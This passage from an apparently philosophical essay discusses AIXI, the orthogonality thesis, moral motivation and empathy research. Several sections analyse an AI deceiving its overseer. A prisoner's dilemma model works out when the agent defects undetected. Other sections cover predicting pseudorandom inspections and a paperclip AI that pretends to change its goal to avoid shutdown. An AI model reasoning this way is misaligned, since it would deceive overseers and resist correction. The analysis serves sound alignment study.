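The panel might be wrong. If some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, one of AIXI's hypotheses could contain them, but they would make no difference to its actions. For example, one program might predict everything the panel will say, while a longer one makes the same predictions but also lists the acts that are really wrong. No observation could favour the longer program, and AIXI would act the same way whichever one it used for its predictions.

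### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this independence the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version that leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for the agent to use. AIXI is his main theoretical example. Designers can turn any goal they can measure into a reward signal, and AIXI's method works equally well for all of them. Since nobody can build AIXI, Armstrong imagines asking a similar super-agent to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the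 same goal. If the super-agent could succeed, a highly intelligent real agent with that goal is possible.

Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal, but they matter here. An AIXI that gets a reward for each paperclip is still pursuing reward, so strictly speaking its final goal is the same whatever its designers reward. The version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter gave a utility function is therefore a better example of an agent whose goal can vary. But ordinary AIXI still shows that even unlimited intelligence needn't give an agent a moral aim beyond the aim it already has.

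Another of Armstrong's arguments concerns an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone with an oracle could connect it to a simpler program that queries it about each available action and picks the one that best serves a given goal, good or bad. Anyone who thinks great intelligence requires a particular goal must therefore hold that nobody could build an oracle. AIXI's equation already has these two parts, because the Bayes mixture predicts the consequences of actions and the search for the highest reward picks the action.

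Some people accept that an amoral superintelligence is possible but expect every superintelligence that people build to converge on much the same morality. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. Designers with immoral goals would try to prevent the convergence if they suspected it, and all of them would have to fail for the prediction to hold. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

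Armstrong treats the orthogonality thesis mainly as a warning to people who design AI that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals and have to work on the goals directly. The thesis is not a claim about which goals are likely.

### Whether a moral belief can motivate

David Hume thought that no belief could move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection leads someone to take it only if she wants a cure or has some other motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as perhaps still the dominant view, but prominent philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, reject it for moral beliefs. Internalists hold the related view that nobody can sincerely judge an action right without having some motivation to do it. Externalists think that moral judgements usually motivate people only because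 of other things those people want.

Internalists can appeal to what happens when people change their minds. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Internalism explains this directly. Externalists reply that they would expect the same thing, because most people want to act morally.

The mathematician Olle Häggström set out how internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate, could threaten the orthogonality thesis. If internalism is true, there are moral truths, and a superintelligence can know them, then it would be motivated to act morally. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that these premises are reasonably popular. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the existence of moral truths,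 and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey doesn't show how many held both views, and Dung thinks that people who believe in moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists already have to account for the amoralist, who may be an excellent professor of ethics but has no inclination to do what he says is right. They can accept that amoralists exist, as long as they deny that an amoralist's statements express sincere moral judgements. An AIXI that wrote a brilliant book on ethics and then blackmailed its overseer would be an amoralist. Internalists would conclude that it had never made a sincere moral judgement, but that conclusion would not protect the overseer.

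A philosopher could make the stronger claim that understanding a moral truth causes a new desire. Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could still hold if this were true. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the new one. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that cause such desires. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. AIXI's design is alien in this way, and nothing it learns can change what it maximises, so the stronger claim can't be true of AIXI, though it may be true of people.

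Even in people, moral judgement may sometimes come without the motivation to act on it. The philosopher Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They score normally on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning, but have particular difficulty acting on social rules and lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged images and events. Her critics reply that these patients may not fully grasp moral concepts, or may feel some motivation after all. The cases still suggest that someone can keep the ability to predict and state moral judgements while losing much of what normally makes people act on them, but they don't refute internalism.

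### Links that AIXI lacks and other systems may have

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning about the world in general depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, developers may find it hard to train a very capable system that does not respond to ethically relevant features. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider its goals, since people can. Dung replies to both arguments that an agent may have these abilities without any motive to use them for moral ends. For example, a paperclip maximiser that can reconsider its goal will usually see that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

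*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values in any real system. The possible consequences of an action multiply so quickly that no computer could evaluate them all, even if it used every particle in the universe. Living things cope by having many partial values, such as a dislike of bitter food, which rule out most options before any reasoning begins. Heylighen thinks language models do something similar by absorbing human values from text, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't propose using human flesh.

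This argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and can evaluate everything. It is instead a reason to doubt that AIXI resembles real agents. It also shows only that a limited agent needs some values to narrow its search. Those values need not be moral ones, such as a dislike of bitter food, and limited agents can still act unethically, as blackmailers do.

Language models offer more encouraging evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models understand morality well and are therefore less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. When asked what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, one model refused to cause unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understands morality, but an amoralist who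 knew what people wanted to hear would give the same answer.

*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. But an AI that adopted objective values would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. It would share human values only where those values were already correct.

### An agent that changes its own goal

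An agent might also adopt new values because doing so serves its old ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to consider their welfare, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This serves its original goal, because it would make no paperclips if they switched it off.

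Such a change is worthwhile only if the agent expects a better result by the standard of its present goal. This usually requires that the agent cares how others will treat it, and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues accept a weak orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in some environment. They reject a strong version, that this holds in every environment, because a more intelligent agent will see more clearly when changing its goal would serve its present one.

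The new values don't have to be good. In a negotiation over \$100, an agent could give itself a horror of accepting less than \$80. It could also become a better blackmailer by making itself more willing to carry out threats. Complete honesty may also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An agent that can't lie announces that a strong castle is strong, so if it stays silent, the attacker knows the castle is weak and destroys it. If the agent can lie, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and only raids the surrounding fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if it can't lie and 2 if it can.

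Pretending to change is better still, if it works. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make one million paperclips if it really changes, two million if it successfully pretends to, and none if the programmers catch it pretending. It should pretend if its chance of success is above one half. The AI in the story changes sincerely because it isn't yet clever enough to be confident of deceiving the programmers. Greater intelligence would raise its chance of success, unless the programmers could inspect its code well enough to detect the deception.

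AIXI can't make this kind of bargain, because none of its actions can alter its equation. An agent with similar abilities and access to its own code could, but Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its original goal, since it wouldn't have to worry about how others treated it. They also predict that in extremely fierce competition, similar AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function. This would be the one best suited to surviving among other AIs, and it might give little weight to people's welfare.

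### What human ethics rests on

Intelligence alone doesn't make people ethical. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) traced ethics to social emotions such as gratitude, sympathy, guilt and shame, which evolved because cooperation benefits individuals. He also thought that the long trend towards equal rights depended on people having roughly equal intelligence. Empathy may be another source of ethics, if people understand the suffering of others partly through the same mental processes that produce their own.

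The evidence that social motives are innate is mixed. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat this. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the 567 included in the analysis, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. But *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in slightly older infants, using a different scene and measuring where they looked instead of what they reached for.

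*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reviews research on how children begin helping others in their first two years. Young children around the world are keen to join in adults' chores, but caregivers' encouragement and praise also influence how helping develops. It is therefore fairly certain that social motives appear early, but much less certain how much of them is present at birth. Among other primates, chimpanzees and orangutans have preferred a generous person to a selfish one in experiments, while *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reports no preference in the hill scene. AIXI starts with none of these motives, and it can learn from praise only what brings reward.

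Research on pain gives some support to the idea that empathy reuses one's own experience. Brain scans show partly similar activity when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain, but this doesn't prove that the same mechanism produces both. Researchers at the University of Vienna therefore gave people a placebo they believed was a painkiller, which reduced both their own pain and their empathy for someone else's. The placebo studies all came from one laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated, although other researchers have reported similar results with the painkiller paracetamol.

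In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to rule out the effect of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural painkillers, in one session and a placebo in another, without telling them what either pill was. The participants received electric shocks and watched another person who seemed to receive them. On naltrexone, people found their own shocks less painful and felt less distress at the other person's, although Braunstein and colleagues had expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy. Their estimates of how much pain the other person was in didn't change significantly.

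The two kinds of distress moved together, which fits the idea of a shared mechanism, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The study was also small, and a separate test with cold water showed no effect on pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports that a placebo gel reduced pain in people's right hands but didn't specifically reduce their empathy for pictures of right hands in pain, so people may share the unpleasantness of another's pain without reproducing where it hurts.

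AIXI has no pain of its own to reuse in understanding an overseer's suffering, so it could model that suffering perfectly and feel no distress. The suffering would matter to its choice only if it affected reward.

Some of the evidence on how people detect cheating comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people work out how to check whether a rule holds. Hibbard cites a 1992 book which reported that most people solve it when the rule concerns a social obligation and fail otherwise. This suggests that the mind has special processes for noticing cheats, though other explanations are possible. People also avoid uncooperative individuals and sometimes punish them. But none of this proves that people behave well because they live among rough equals. That argument goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, and a simple game shows what it implies for AIXI.

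### Cheating an overseer again and again

AIXI and its overseer play a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. AIXI's discount factor is 0.9. The overseer cooperates until she detects a defection and then defects in every later round. She detects each defection with probability $q$.

Permanent cooperation is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ to the agent. After a detection, the best it can do is defect as well, which is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ from the next round on. If it always defects, its expected total $D$ satisfies

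$$D = 5 + 0.9\,\big[(1-q)\,D + 10\,q\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{5+9q}{0.1+0.9q}$$

Cooperation is at least as good when $D \le 30$, which gives $q \ge 1/9$.

| Chance that she detects a defection | Value of always defecting | Value of always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 5% | 37.6 | 30 |
| 1 in 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 24.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 14 | 30 |

A one-in-nine chance of detection is a low threshold, and most people who cheat a colleague every day probably run a greater risk. AIXI differs because it can predict when the overseer will be tired, which records she will check and what she will believe if something looks wrong. It defects if it can keep the chance of detection below one in nine. Even if she would detect half of an ordinary person's attempted defections, AIXI will still defect when it expects her to miss it.

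She could respond by inspecting at random. If inspections always reveal defection and she inspects with a probability of one in eight, the agent does better by cooperating. AIXI can't predict a truly random choice, but with enough observations it could predict a computer's pseudorandom numbers, because a short program produces them. She would also have to make sure the agent couldn't tamper with the inspections.

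Detection deters the agent only if the overseer can also punish it. Suppose the agent has become so powerful that it still gets 2.8 a round after she stops cooperating. Even certain detection would not deter it, because defecting once and then being punished earns $5 + 0.9 \times 28 = 30.2$. If she can still reduce its payoff to the original 1 a round, an agent that looks further ahead is easier to deter. With a discount factor of 0.99, she needs to detect only one defection in 99.

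If guilt over betraying someone who cooperates takes 2 points off the 5, a person gains nothing from the betrayal, even when nobody could ever find out. Human ethics can therefore still keep people cooperating when some betrayals would go undetected, while AIXI's good behaviour in this game depends entirely on what it expects to happen if it defects.

### Whether morality could arise by accident

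In his 2003 exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky argued that the AI that people would consider morally best must contain a "critical string", a piece of information too long to arise by chance. In his view, developers could get this string only by transferring it from existing humans or by recreating the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. He thought an AI with a worse morality that still didn't kill everyone would be nearly as hard to produce.

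Yudkowsky never gave the string's length. If it were 1,000 bits long, fair coin tosses would produce it with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, but training isn't much like tossing coins. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which may transfer some of the string from existing humans, as he allowed. The model may, however, use that information only to make predictions. AIXI would learn that information too, because it needs it to predict people, but its goal wouldn't change.

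Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about how to put such information into the goal. In 2001, Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness, which a built-in recogniser would detect. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if its recogniser counted them as smiles.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth.

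Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that nobody hands the AI its code to check whether it does what the programmers meant: "The AI *is* the code." Early on, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles outweighs people's frowns. He added that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example, but introducing it would have taken too much space.

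AIXI would know that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, and could predict how Hibbard would object to it. But if its built-in recogniser scored a happy person 0.7 and a smiley face 0.9, AIXI would make smiley faces. Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine could tell the two apart, but as Yudkowsky rightly pointed out, this doesn't help unless the part of the machine that sets its goal can too.

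Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004. The machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. The revision would let people correct some mistakes, but it is circular, because if the machine once counted a smiling doll as a person, the doll's apparent agreement would influence what the machine recognised as a person next. Hibbard's later designs, in which present people grade possible futures, avoid part of this problem by fixing whose grades count.

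### Ethical behaviour, ethical motives and human-like ethics

Someone who wants an ethical AI may want it to behave well, to care about people for their own sake, or to have a conscience like a human's. An agent can behave well without caring about people or having such a conscience, and it could care about people without being much like a human.

AIXI itself can at most behave ethically. Its overseers can get it to do so by rewarding good conduct, as long as AIXI never expects to gain more by other means. In the game, this requires inspections it can't predict or corrupt, and a punishment it can't escape. Designers could also restrict its behaviour directly, for example with a suitable dogmatic prior.

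To give an unbounded agent ethical motives, designers would have to replace AIXI's reward with a utility function that scores how well people's lives go, or make the agent a value learner. The orthogonality thesis implies that this is possible, because it holds that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, including a good one. An agent with such a goal and unlimited computing power would search for ways to help people as thoroughly as AIXI searches for reward, without needing guilt or empathy. The designers would still face the problem Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about, which is how to specify the goal correctly. The agent would pursue the goal they gave it even if it knew they had meant something else.

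Human-like ethics would probably require copying much of a human mind. Bostrom mentions that one way for an AI to inherit a person's motives is to emulate their brain in detail on a computer, though he warns that copying or later improvements could corrupt those motives. The result wouldn't necessarily be good. Armstrong points out that human motives include those of saints and serial killers, and Hibbard thought it would be very dangerous to give machines anger or jealousy.

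Even a copy of a decent person might not stay decent with unlimited computing power. In the repeated game, someone whose guilt takes 1 point off each betrayal cooperates if others would detect at least one betrayal in 18. Her equals would probably detect betrayals often enough to keep her honest. If she could predict others as well as AIXI could, she would often have a safe opportunity to cheat, and her guilt alone would not stop her.
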